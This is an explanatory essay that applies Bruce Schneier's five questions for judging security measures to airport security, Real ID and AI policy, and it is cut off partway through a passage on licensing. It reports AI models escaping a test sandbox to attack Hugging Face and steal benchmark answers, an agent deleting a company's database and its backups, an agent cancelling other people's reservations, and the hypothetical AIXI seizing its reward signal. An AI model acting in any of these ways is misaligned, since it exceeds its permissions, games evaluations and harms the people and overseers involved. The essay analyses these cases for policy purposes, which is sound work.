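# Schneier's five questions for judging a security measure, applied to AI policy

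## The five questions and where they came from

In 2002 and 2003, the American security technologist Bruce Schneier published five questions for judging security measures, meaning anything people do to prevent or limit harm. The questions cover what a measure protects, what threatens that thing, how well the measure works, what new risks it creates and what it costs. Schneier wrote them during the American argument over terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and most of his examples come from airports and identity cards. But he intended them for any security measure, and they fit the laws, company policies and treaties that people now propose for artificial intelligence.

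Schneier began as a designer of ciphers, and in the 1990s he believed that strong encryption would guarantee privacy. He came to think that "crypto solved the wrong problem," as he told Charles Mann for *Homeland Insecurity*, a 2002 profile in The Atlantic. The profile includes the sort of case that changed his mind. FBI agents wanted to read an encrypted file on the computer of Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected mobster. The encryption was sound, but they got around it by breaking into his office and installing a device that recorded his keystrokes, including the passphrase.

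After the attacks, he thought he saw the same error on a national scale. Mann reports that the Pentagon office that deals with technology companies received more than 12,000 proposals for high-tech security measures in the first five months. In his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2001) described vendors hurrying to sell Congress on a national identity card.

### Two versions of the list

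Schneier published the first version of the five questions in the April 15, 2002 issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He complained that politicians and salesmen were asking the public to make decisions about security, and that the public had no idea how. People in computer security made such decisions all the time, so he offered their method to everyone else as a "foolproof, five-step, security analysis". He revised it for his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), whose opening chapter is *All Security Involves Trade-offs*.

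| *Crypto-Gram*, April 2002 | *Beyond Fear*, 2003 |
|---|---|
| 1. What problem does it solve? | 1. What assets are you trying to protect? |
| | 2. What are the risks to these assets? |
| 2. How well does it solve the problem? | 3. How well does the security solution mitigate those risks? |
| 3. What new problems does it add? | 4. What other risks does the security solution cause? |
| 4. What are the economic and social costs? | 5. What costs and trade-offs does the security solution impose? |
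| 5. Given the above, is it worth the costs? | No number: Is the security solution worth it? |

Splitting "problem" into assets and risks requires a more specific answer. A supporter of face recognition at airports can answer the 2002 question with just "terrorism." Under the 2003 wording, the supporter also has to name what is being protected, and Schneier says that an airplane, an airport, commercial aviation and a whole nation are different security problems with different solutions.

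In the book, Schneier also takes the verdict off the list of steps. The newsletter had included it as "the easy step", which people skipped anyway. The book's five steps examine a proposed security measure, and the reader must then decide whether reducing the old risks is worth the new risks and other trade-offs combined. Schneier no longer calls the method foolproof. He writes that applying it to real situations is "hard work" and that the comparison "can quickly become very complex and subjective".

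### The terms, and the mistakes the questions catch

In the book, Schneier defines security as "preventing adverse consequences from the intentional and unwarranted actions of others". He treats protection against accidents separately, as safety. He admits that the line is somewhat arbitrary and that he draws it to keep the book's scope manageable. He thinks safety is often more important, since accidents far outnumber attacks. An attacker is whoever performs the unwarranted action, with or without malice, and need not be human; one of his examples is a tiger trying to get into a Land Rover.

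Assets are the objects of attack, anything from a single diamond to a nation's infrastructure. Schneier complains that a surprising number of people skip the seemingly basic question of which assets a measure protects, and end up with measures that have no stated purpose. In 2002 he gave the national identity card and wider internet surveillance as examples. He thought investigators already had more information than they could analyze, and that nobody had explained why they needed more.

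The question about risks relies on the book's distinction between a threat and a risk. A threat is a way an attacker could attack. According to Scott Granneman's notes on the book, risk includes both how likely the threat is and how serious a successful attack would be. Ramsey (2003), in *Risky Business?*, a review for The Seattle Times, gives the example of skyscrapers. Someone might fly an airplane into any of them, but the risk to any given building is small, so it would be a mistake to treat this frightening possibility as a likely one.

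Schneier himself is a little careless with the two terms. *Beyond Fear a Security Primer for Troubled Minds* notes that he defines them on page 20 and confuses them on page 130. Similarly, his explanation of the question about risks lists the consequences of an attack, the attackers, their methods and their motives, but omits likelihood, which anyone using the list has to add.

To judge effectiveness, Schneier looks at how a measure performs in real situations against real attackers, including how it fails, rather than relying on the seller's claims. He later wrote about this habit of thought as the "security mindset". He often criticized face recognition. Mann works through one vendor's claim of 99.32 percent accuracy. Suppose the remaining 0.68 percent is the share of innocent faces that the software wrongly flags. About 25 million passengers used Boston's Logan Airport in 2001, so the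 software would have produced 170,000 false alarms, almost 500 a day, and the guards would soon have learned to ignore it.

A measure can fail here and stay popular. In the book, Schneier calls such measures security theater because they "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (quoted in Barry Popik's entry *Security Theater*). One of his examples was the National Guard troops who stood in airports after the attacks with rifles but no ammunition. Ramsey notes that Schneier did not dismiss even this, since Americans were overreacting to the actual risk and needed to feel better. The phrase spread quickly, and by July 2007 Kip Hawley, who ran the Transportation Security Administration, was using it to describe his own agency's ban on cigarette lighters. In *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?* (2009), Schneier gives a stricter definition, under which the measure does nothing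 for actual security. Few measures do exactly nothing, so in practice the label tends to cover those that do very little.

Schneier's question about other risks concerns unintended consequences. The new problems a measure creates must be smaller than the old ones. His best example is the car ignition that thieves cannot hot-wire. In *Security Risks of Biometrics*, Schneier (2005) recalls from the book that carjackings rose in Russia, where such ignitions are common, because thieves who could no longer start a parked car went after the driver. Fewer cars may have been stolen overall, but drivers were in more danger. Mann calls this subtractive failure, in which a measure leaves people less secure than they were without it, and distinguishes it from the simple failure of a measure that does not work.

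Every security system involves trade-offs, in which people give up money, convenience, comfort, freedoms or other things. People go wrong when they show that a measure works without considering what they would give up for it. Schneier points out that banning commercial aircraft would improve security, and that limiting all cars to 40 miles an hour would make it harder for criminals to outrun the police, but society does neither. Granneman's notes give the example of shops, which keep their fitting rooms even though most shoplifting happens there, because removing them would lose more in sales than it saved in stolen clothes. Trade-offs still matter when the feared harm is very large. *Beyond Fear* dismisses as "patent nonsense" the idea that a terrible enough attack justifies doing everything in our power to prevent it, in a passage quoted on the Berkman Klein Center's page for the book.

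### The airline verdict

Schneier closed the April 2002 essay by writing that only two of the airline security measures introduced since the attacks had any real value: reinforcing the cockpit door and convincing passengers to fight back. He wrote that the rest ranged from marginal improvements to placebos.

The newsletter does not explain the choice, but Mann's article, five months later, does. Both measures work no matter how the hijackers got on board, what weapons they have or what names they used. Neither measure depends on a secret, which matters to Schneier because he follows the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a good system stays safe even when the enemy knows how it works. A hijacker who learns the screening procedures can plan around them, but gains nothing from knowing in advance that the passengers will resist. The two measures also don't take away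 anyone's civil liberties.

Mann had seen the opposite kind of system at the Seattle airport. A concession worker ran through a metal detector and vanished onto the airport's subway. The authorities quickly identified the worker, but they still had to empty every terminal and screen everyone again, including passengers already in their seats. This delayed flights across the country. Schneier commented that airport security "fails badly".

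He kept to the verdict for years. He repeated it to Jeffrey Goldberg in *The Things He Carried*, and in Reason's *Security Theater* (2007) he wavered only over sky marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights ("I'm on the fence"). He still supported some security spending. In the same newsletter, he approved of better protection for dams and reservoirs, new evacuation plans for buildings, and a rule against storing railcars full of hazardous chemicals in the middle of cities.

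All of this is an expert's reasoning, unsupported by measurement. Schneier concedes in the book that nobody knows how many attacks were prevented or deterred before September 2001, because security that works is usually invisible. That uncertainty applies to both the passenger screening he dismisses and the two measures he favors.

### The identity card

The fullest worked example is Real ID. In February 2005 Congressman James Sensenbrenner attached the Real ID Act to a defense appropriations bill, and it became law without hearings or a floor debate. The act forces every state to issue driver's licenses under common, stricter rules, which in effect turns the license into a national identity card. Schneier (2007) argues against it in *Real-ID*, an essay for The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He does not number his questions there, but his points fit easily under them.

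He is vague about what the card was meant to protect. *REAL ID* (Sununu, 2006), a column by a senator who opposed the law, is more specific. The 9/11 Commission had asked for federal standards on identity documents to make it harder for terrorists to enter airplanes and government buildings with falsely obtained documents. The assets, then, are the airplanes, the buildings and the people in them, and the threat is an attacker with falsely obtained documents.

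It is unclear how much that threat had to do with September 11, and the accounts conflict. Schneier's essay says that two of the hijackers carried valid Virginia licenses in fake names. Two months later, in the Senate testimony *Will REAL ID Actually Make Us Safer?*, Schneier (2007) gave the number as three and added that they had bribed a clerk. Mann, relying on the FBI, had written in 2002 that all the hijackers seemed to be who they said they were, though some had obtained their documents by fraud. The card does poorly on any of these accounts, because a bribed clerk can issue a genuine Real ID and a hijacker traveling under his own name would pass the check.

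Schneier has many objections to the effectiveness of national ID cards. People will forge the card, as they forged the new $20 bill before its release. Offices will issue it based on other documents, which are all easier to fake. Americans lose about 20 percent of their identity documents every year, so there must be a second system for people without a card, and attackers can abuse that one too. Checking cards is also very dull work, and the people who do it make mistakes. But his main objection would apply even to a flawless card, because knowing someone's name doesn't reveal their intentions. Neither Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, nor the London subway bombers had earlier links to terrorism. In *ID Cards and Security*, Schneier opposes national cards more because they won't work than because of privacy or expense.

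He is probably too harsh in not counting deterrence as a benefit of a better card. He grants that the card raises the price of forgery, and the higher price ought to deter some forgers, even if it doesn't deter a well-funded terrorist group.

Most of the new risks come from the databases behind the card. Real ID needs some fifty linked databases of private information, accessible from airline counters, police cars and schools. Schneier says computer scientists do not know how to secure such a system against outside hackers or the thousands of insiders with access. According to the testimony, the law could also put survivors of domestic violence in physical danger, because their home addresses would appear on the card and in the database. False alarms are another problem, because terrorists are so rare that almost everyone who fits a terrorist's profile will be innocent.

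Schneier also argues that a hard-to-forge card can increase identity theft. If everyone carries one trusted card, banks, shops and offices will rely on it for more purposes and make fewer other checks, so a criminal who forges one, or gets one issued in another person's name, can commit much more fraud with it. *Astrologers and National ID Cards*, a Shostack + Friends Blog post that puts the 2002 version of the questions to supporters of a card, adds a legal reason. Once the card counts as trustworthy, nobody who relies on it will be liable for negligence, so lenders have less reason to check applicants carefully.

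The mechanism is plausible, but it shows only that total losses could increase. Total losses are the number of thefts multiplied by the average loss from each. The card should reduce the number of thefts and raise the average loss. Total losses rise only if the second effect is larger, and Schneier has no estimate of either.

He takes his cost estimate from a study by the associations of governors, state legislatures and motor vehicle administrators, which estimated $11 billion over five years, or about $37 for each of 295 million people. By the Senate hearing in May 2007, the latest figure he had seen was $20 billion. He also counts the loss of privacy and the harm to innocent people whom the system flags. He concludes that Real ID is a "lousy security trade-off" and that Congress should scrap it.

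Another witness at that hearing, Carafano (2007), came to the opposite conclusion. Speaking for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, he argued in *Making REAL ID A Reality* that national standards would help keep the country safe, made economic sense and could respect constitutional liberties. He was defending standards for credentials that people present for a federal purpose, which is a bit narrower than the card Schneier attacked. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the measure is and what it is for, which is where the list starts.

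### What the list leaves out

Early in the Real ID essay, Schneier asks whether the security benefit is worth $11 billion. He says that a cost estimate exists and only a security estimate is missing, and he offers to "take a crack at it". He then gives no number, only reasons to think the benefit is small. That may be enough in this case, because the exact cost of a measure hardly matters if it achieves almost nothing, but it would not be enough for a measure that worked fairly well and cost a great deal.

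Schneier writes in the book that "It's hard to quantify any of the steps, including the threat," and that sometimes a best guess has to do. One way to work around the missing numbers is break-even arithmetic, which finds how likely a harm must be for a measure to repay its cost. He also doesn't say how much weight to give privacy or convenience against safety. In Switzerland, according to Granneman's notes, only the manufacturer can copy certain house keys, at the owner's written request, and many families make do with one or two. Many Americans would find that maddening, and the five questions don't settle whose locks are better.

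Schneier regards such choices as "personal decisions", and CIO Insight's *Book Review* reduces them to how much a person is willing to pay. That is reasonable for a door lock, but a law binds people who would have chosen differently, so it also needs a rule for who decides. The book covers the politics under the heading of agendas: each party to a decision has its own interests, some unrelated to security, and a careful reader should find out what they are. Schneier's *Airplane Security* gives the example of the flight attendants' union, which protested when the authorities relaxed the rules on what passengers could carry aboard. He observes that strict screening is a perfectly sensible trade-off for the attendants, because it makes them slightly safer while the passengers bear the burden. The passengers might answer the same five questions and oppose it, and Schneier has no rule for choosing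 between the two answers.

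## The first two questions: what an AI measure protects, and from what

People who study the dangers of AI know Schneier mostly for the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a thing could fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about it in two pieces in 2017. *AI safety mindset* (Yudkowsky, 2017) quotes Schneier's example of SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner. Owners were meant to paint it on their valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

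Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to apply this security mindset to their own systems. The researcher Marcus Hutter had described AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal, and imagined that its creators would train it by controlling the signal. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal from its creators. This would not be a malfunction, since AIXI pursues only reward. The phrase "security mindset" is still used, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the 2008 essay in which Schneier explained it.

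Schneier's five questions are for deciding whether a defense is worth having, while the security mindset is a way of designing a system to depend on fewer assumptions. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, illustrates the mindset with a file of passwords. An ordinary worried programmer hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Someone with the security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, which is enough to check a password but doesn't reveal it. The design then doesn't depend on keeping the file unreadable. Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that improves itself overnight. Another person had told him that very fast improvement was unlikely. He answered that designers should not have to guess, and should build the system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it.

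This advice is good when the safer design takes little effort, as hashing a password does. It is much less helpful when the defense is burdensome. A person with the security mindset can always think of another way for an AI system to do harm, but a government considering a burdensome law also has to know how likely the harm is and what it would give up to prevent it. The five questions cover those matters, and the mindset helps mainly with finding threats and testing whether a measure works.

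No published analysis appears to apply all five questions to a specific AI policy, but some papers cover parts of them under other names. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separately lists the unintended consequences of controlling AI chips and the reasons such controls might fail. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes an AI-powered tool for comparing hundreds of policies by explicit criteria, with the value judgments made visible.

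### What the Mythos release protected

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Anthropic limited access to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. *The Mythos Question* (Lie and Schneier, 2026), an essay on what this did and didn't achieve, reports that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

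Widely used software is the most obvious asset to protect, and the restricted release protected it well. The Firefox team had early access to Mythos and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser, compared with 22 from its earlier work with another Anthropic model. Schneier agreed with the team that the technology favors defenders, as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

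The restriction on the release is about right for protecting Firefox, but it may be too tight if the asset is the lives of people who depend on hospitals and power grids. Language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects. Lie and Schneier point out that medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks run on much less familiar code. Mythos is less likely to find flaws in that code unaided, but an attacker who knows the field could supply the missing knowledge. Most defenders who know the field do not work at the 50 organizations. Lie and Schneier therefore want broader, structured access for academic researchers and for specialists in areas like medical device security.

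If the asset is human control over AI, the restriction did almost nothing to protect it, because a model can cause trouble before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, on a benchmark of hacking ability. It had turned off the safety filters and cut the models off from the internet. As Schneier recounts in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the benchmark's answers.

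Another possible asset is a country's lead over its rivals. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable, a more constrained version of Mythos. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using it. Schneier (2026) writes in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that the company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. The shutdown failed to preserve an American advantage because Americans lost the model too, but it did more to keep attackers from using Fable than the order required. Access had returned by the end of July, when Schneier complained that Fable refused to edit one of his essays.

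Finally, a measure can protect the company that adopts it. Schneier called the Mythos announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and said it had worked. He also mentions speculation that Anthropic lacked the chips to offer the model widely and used security as an excuse. Neither point shows that the restriction was a bad idea, and Lie and Schneier treat the restriction as evidence that the company was serious. But a company with something to gain should provide more evidence than Anthropic did. It reported that its security contractors agreed with the model 89 percent of the time on how severe the flaws were. It did not report how often Mythos flagged sound code. Outside researchers have found that similar models catch nearly every real bug but also report plausible but nonexistent flaws in code that developers have already fixed.

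Lie and Schneier object most that Anthropic alone decided which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say. The essay calls for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Most of this would give outsiders information they need to answer the five questions, though the essay does not mention the list. Lie and Schneier say less about who should make the decision instead. They expect regulation eventually, after a long consultation. Licensing developers would be one way to give a government the final word.

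### Marginal risk

After identifying the asset a measure protects, an analyst needs to establish the marginal risk, which is how much the threat adds to what people could already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. An analyst using the framework identifies a threat, describes the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues examined several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little research to say what the marginal risk was.

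That finding is now out of date for cyberattacks. Mythos found flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure that thousands of developers had missed, and it wrote the attacks itself. The risk of cyberattacks is now much higher than it would be without AI.

Any one model adds much less, however, when compared with other models. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos findings with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already made generally available, was about as capable as Mythos, according to a May essay listed on Schneier's 2026 *Essays* page. In June, Schneier assumed that competing frontier models were at most a few months behind Mythos and open models less than a year behind (Berkman Klein Center, *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*, 2026). By the end of July,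 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open model that rivaled the American ones.

Schneier relies a little too much on Aisle's result. In April he distinguished finding a flaw from turning it into an attack, and said that finding flaws to fix them is the easier task for an AI. Aisle had reproduced the flaw-finding. In July he cited the same result to support his claim that "lots of models could have done the same thing" as OpenAI's. The claim is plausible given Kimi K3, but Aisle's work does not establish it.

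Open models also help the defense. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack on its network, the leading American models couldn't help, because OpenAI and Anthropic limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, counts this as an advantage of open models, and attackers' ability to remove the safeguards as a disadvantage. He thinks the implications are complex and not yet clear. He also thinks OpenAI's test, which ran with guardrails off, shows something like an upper bound on the danger.

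A regulator who compares each new model only with the last one could approve every model and end up with a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe Mythos as one incremental step in a long series, and warn that people discount large changes that arrive in small steps. Models from a month earlier might have found the same flaws as Mythos, but models from five years earlier could not have.

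The right comparison depends on the measure. If Anthropic withholds one model, attackers can still use the others, so the baseline is what they can do with those. A treaty restricting every developer would control the other models too, so it makes more sense to compare the world with the treaty to the world without it. Evidence about what the other models can do may therefore make the case for withholding one model look weak without affecting the case for a treaty.

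### A threat with no past frequency

Marginal risk is hard to estimate for cyberattacks, even though there are attacks to study and models to test. It is harder to estimate for humanity permanently losing control of an AI system, which has never happened but which some people think is the most important threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes it, they argue that the major AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. They don't find past experience reassuring. In an image from the book, which Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, the companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, except the top rung, which explodes and kills everyone.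 Nobody knows which rung is the top, so having climbed four rungs safely is very little evidence that the fifth is safe.

Critics reply that an argument of this kind is too hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call such arguments *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an obvious interest, since they are answering people who say their work will destroy the world, but their complaint is reasonable. If nothing short of the catastrophe could count as evidence, a government has no good way to revise its estimate. Kraus (2025) states his reservation in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Currier (2025) quotes a Guardian reviewer who recalls failed predictions of catastrophe, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but concedes that a person can be "overconfident,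 inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

The reviewer is right to concede this, because a bad record is a reason to trust the forecaster less but is little evidence about the ladder. Without a past frequency, the likelihood in Schneier's second question has to be estimated from arguments about how AI systems work, on which informed people disagree. The lack of a frequency doesn't show that the probability is either zero or high.

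AI agents have already failed in smaller ways. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Schneier and Raghavan describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another booked someone into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. These cases make it harder to dismiss the idea that an AI would act against its developers' wishes. In each case, though, the AI was still pursuing its task, and the harm was far smaller than human extinction. A big part of the dispute is how much we can infer about the risk of extinction from these smaller failures.

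In 2003, Schneier limited security to intentional acts and left accidents to safety, though his attackers did not have to be human or malicious. He used a broader definition in a later discussion of AI. According to Aspiration, which hosted the session, he said that security means the system is behaving as expected. Loss of control is a security failure under that definition.

Other people think the main threat comes from humans who use AI to attack others or gain power over them. In 2023 Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded to a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. They thought most of its signers believed that runaway AI was a way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. If so, they argued, more urgent risks deserved more weight. They said AI was already causing concentrated harm, and in the hands of "power-hungry governments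 and unscrupulous corporations" it would undermine freedom. This view has the advantage that the attackers exist and their motives are familiar. It shows that other harms are closer and easier to study, but not that loss of control is unlikely.

Policy depends heavily on which threat takes priority. Keeping powerful models inside a few trusted companies makes sense as a defense against criminals, but it is a poor defense against the companies themselves. Releasing models openly spreads power more widely but also gives criminals access to them. Neither approach does much about a system that its own developers cannot control.

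### Where Schneier stands

Schneier has mostly worried about people, and his public statements about extinction are harder to follow. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Schneier signed it, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies among the other signers.

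Two days later, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He had read the sentence as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk that was serious but no reason to panic. He admitted he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and resolved to stop signing group statements. He also quoted his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which he expected to see any new security risks from AI "coming long before they get here". Yudkowsky and Soares use their ladder to deny this. If Schneier is right, a threat with no past frequency will have one in time for people to respond.

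In 2025 Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his blurb, reproduced in MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he calls the book "sober but highly readable" and says that both skeptics and believers need to understand its arguments. He could recommend reading it without believing the claim in its title. But he also describes its subject as "the very real risks of AI", which is more sympathetic to the book's concerns than his 2023 post would suggest.

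His policy essays are about other threats. In August 2025, Kidd, Schneier and Lee, in *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, argued for stricter enforcement of American export controls on advanced chips. They wanted chip companies to face much larger penalties, like those in banking, where TD Bank had recently paid almost $2 billion over its weak controls on money laundering. These measures were meant to protect the American military advantage from Russia and China.

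That December, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) opposed a plan to stop American states from regulating AI. It called the concentration of power in trillion-dollar companies "the most dangerous impact of AI today" and described the states as the only effective check on it. *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier, 2026) raises the same worry, criticizes companies for keeping their safety trade-offs secret, and calls for publicly funded alternatives. In October 2026, Schneier and Seva Gunitsky wrote about how AI strengthens dictators.

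Schneier has moved away from control altogether as a defense against cyberattacks. In June 2026 he described AI as a universal adviser for people who want to do harm, and said that defenders would have to use it too. In his July essay about the OpenAI hack, he called all attempts at control "futile", including limited releases, export controls on models and chips, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research. He wrote that most such measures apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run on their own computers. He would accept global rules but thinks they are close to impossible now, so he wants defenders to have the best models available.

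Schneier had asked for tougher chip controls less than a year before, which the July essay doesn't mention. The release of Kimi K3 may account for some of the change. The two essays are also about protecting different things. Chip controls succeed in protecting a military lead if they slow a rival down, even if some chips get through. But they can't protect every computer a criminal might reach once anyone can download a single capable model. The controls could be worth enforcing for the first purpose even if they are useless for the second, so calling them "futile" is too sweeping by the standard of Schneier's own first question.

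## The third and fourth questions: whether the measure works, and what new risks it creates

Schneier's third question is how well a measure works, and he answered it for attempts to control AI when he called them "futile" in July 2026. The answer depends heavily on what attackers do once they notice the measure, since they may adapt to it or find a substitute for whatever it denies them.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a small example of adaptation. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to help people prepare defenses against such articles. When the team kept only the Grover articles that got past a detector, those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way, so the detector's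 score on unfiltered articles overstates how well it would work against such a propagandist.

Whether users can switch to another model matters at least as much. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) finds that guardrails, the limits a company puts on what its model will do, are modestly effective when the company runs the model on its own computers. He thinks stopping sophisticated users is impractical because they can switch to open models. Guardrails can still be useful, however. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a precaution only by the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less skill and computing power.

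Schneier's fourth question covers side effects that put people in danger. These are separate from a measure's cost, because a measure that creates more danger than it removes would be a bad idea even if it were free. Guardrails had this kind of side effect when they kept Hugging Face from using the leading American models after the attack on its network.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

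Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results.

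The model got steadily better at hacking as this training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through its general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot's narrow stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company may also have had regulators in mind. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws.

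Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

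| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro shows the effect of the removal, whereas comparing K3 with its successor shows only a large increase in hacking skill. The score rose by 47.7 percentage points over K3, but would have risen by 57.2 without the removal, so the removal canceled about a sixth of the increase. Most of the remaining ability probably comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

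The removal worked by Moonshot's own standard, because the released version does not beat DeepSeek's open model on this test, as the unfiltered version would have. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the removal did very little to keep hacking tools from criminals, because 81 percent is still a high score and criminals can use DeepSeek's model instead.

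This relative standard has the same weakness as comparing each new model only with the last one. As closed models improve, Moonshot can keep its promise and still release open models that are much better at hacking.

The score also doesn't account for attackers adapting. Moonshot tested the model as released, but anyone who downloads the weights can continue the training, which Rescorla notes is fairly cheap compared with building a model from nothing. An attacker could try to restore the missing skill, or let the model make more than three attempts. Moonshot can't recall the weights if somebody succeeds.

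The tasks also don't cover everything a hacker does. A hint about a known flaw helps a lot, and breaking one program is only part of an attack on an organization. British and American government evaluators had the older K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Moonshot's test gives little idea of how much removing the data would affect such a long attack.

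The removal probably created a new risk by making the model somewhat worse at defense. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect their own software, especially old code that gets little attention. Proving that a flaw is dangerous often takes the same skill as exploiting it. The loss is likely small, for the same reason that the benefit is.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic took a different sort of measure when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said it was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend) and that no incident had prompted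 it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of those six weeks.

This is a forecast, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. But a small number makes sense, because other companies can keep training and one of them may reach the dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research, so during the six weeks its staff may find improvements that make up some of the lost time.

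The forecast is about timing, but Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment. If Anthropic's engineers used the six weeks to fix a vulnerability that someone would have used to steal the next model, the delay would be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. To judge the delay by that aim, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic fixed in that time and whether it could have made the same fixes while training continued.

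The figure of two or three days also leaves out the rest of the announcement. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If other companies copied any of this, the effect could be much larger. But they could also use the time to overtake Anthropic, which would create a new risk if the new leader were less careful. A halt agreement is meant to remove that risk by binding competitors too.

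### Licensing and the concentration of power

A government could instead require developers to get permission before they train or release a powerful model. In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued that this could leave society in more danger. He was responding to a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and some means of enforcing them, possibly licenses. The argument of Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, runs roughly as follows:

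1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that people will never use it for harm.
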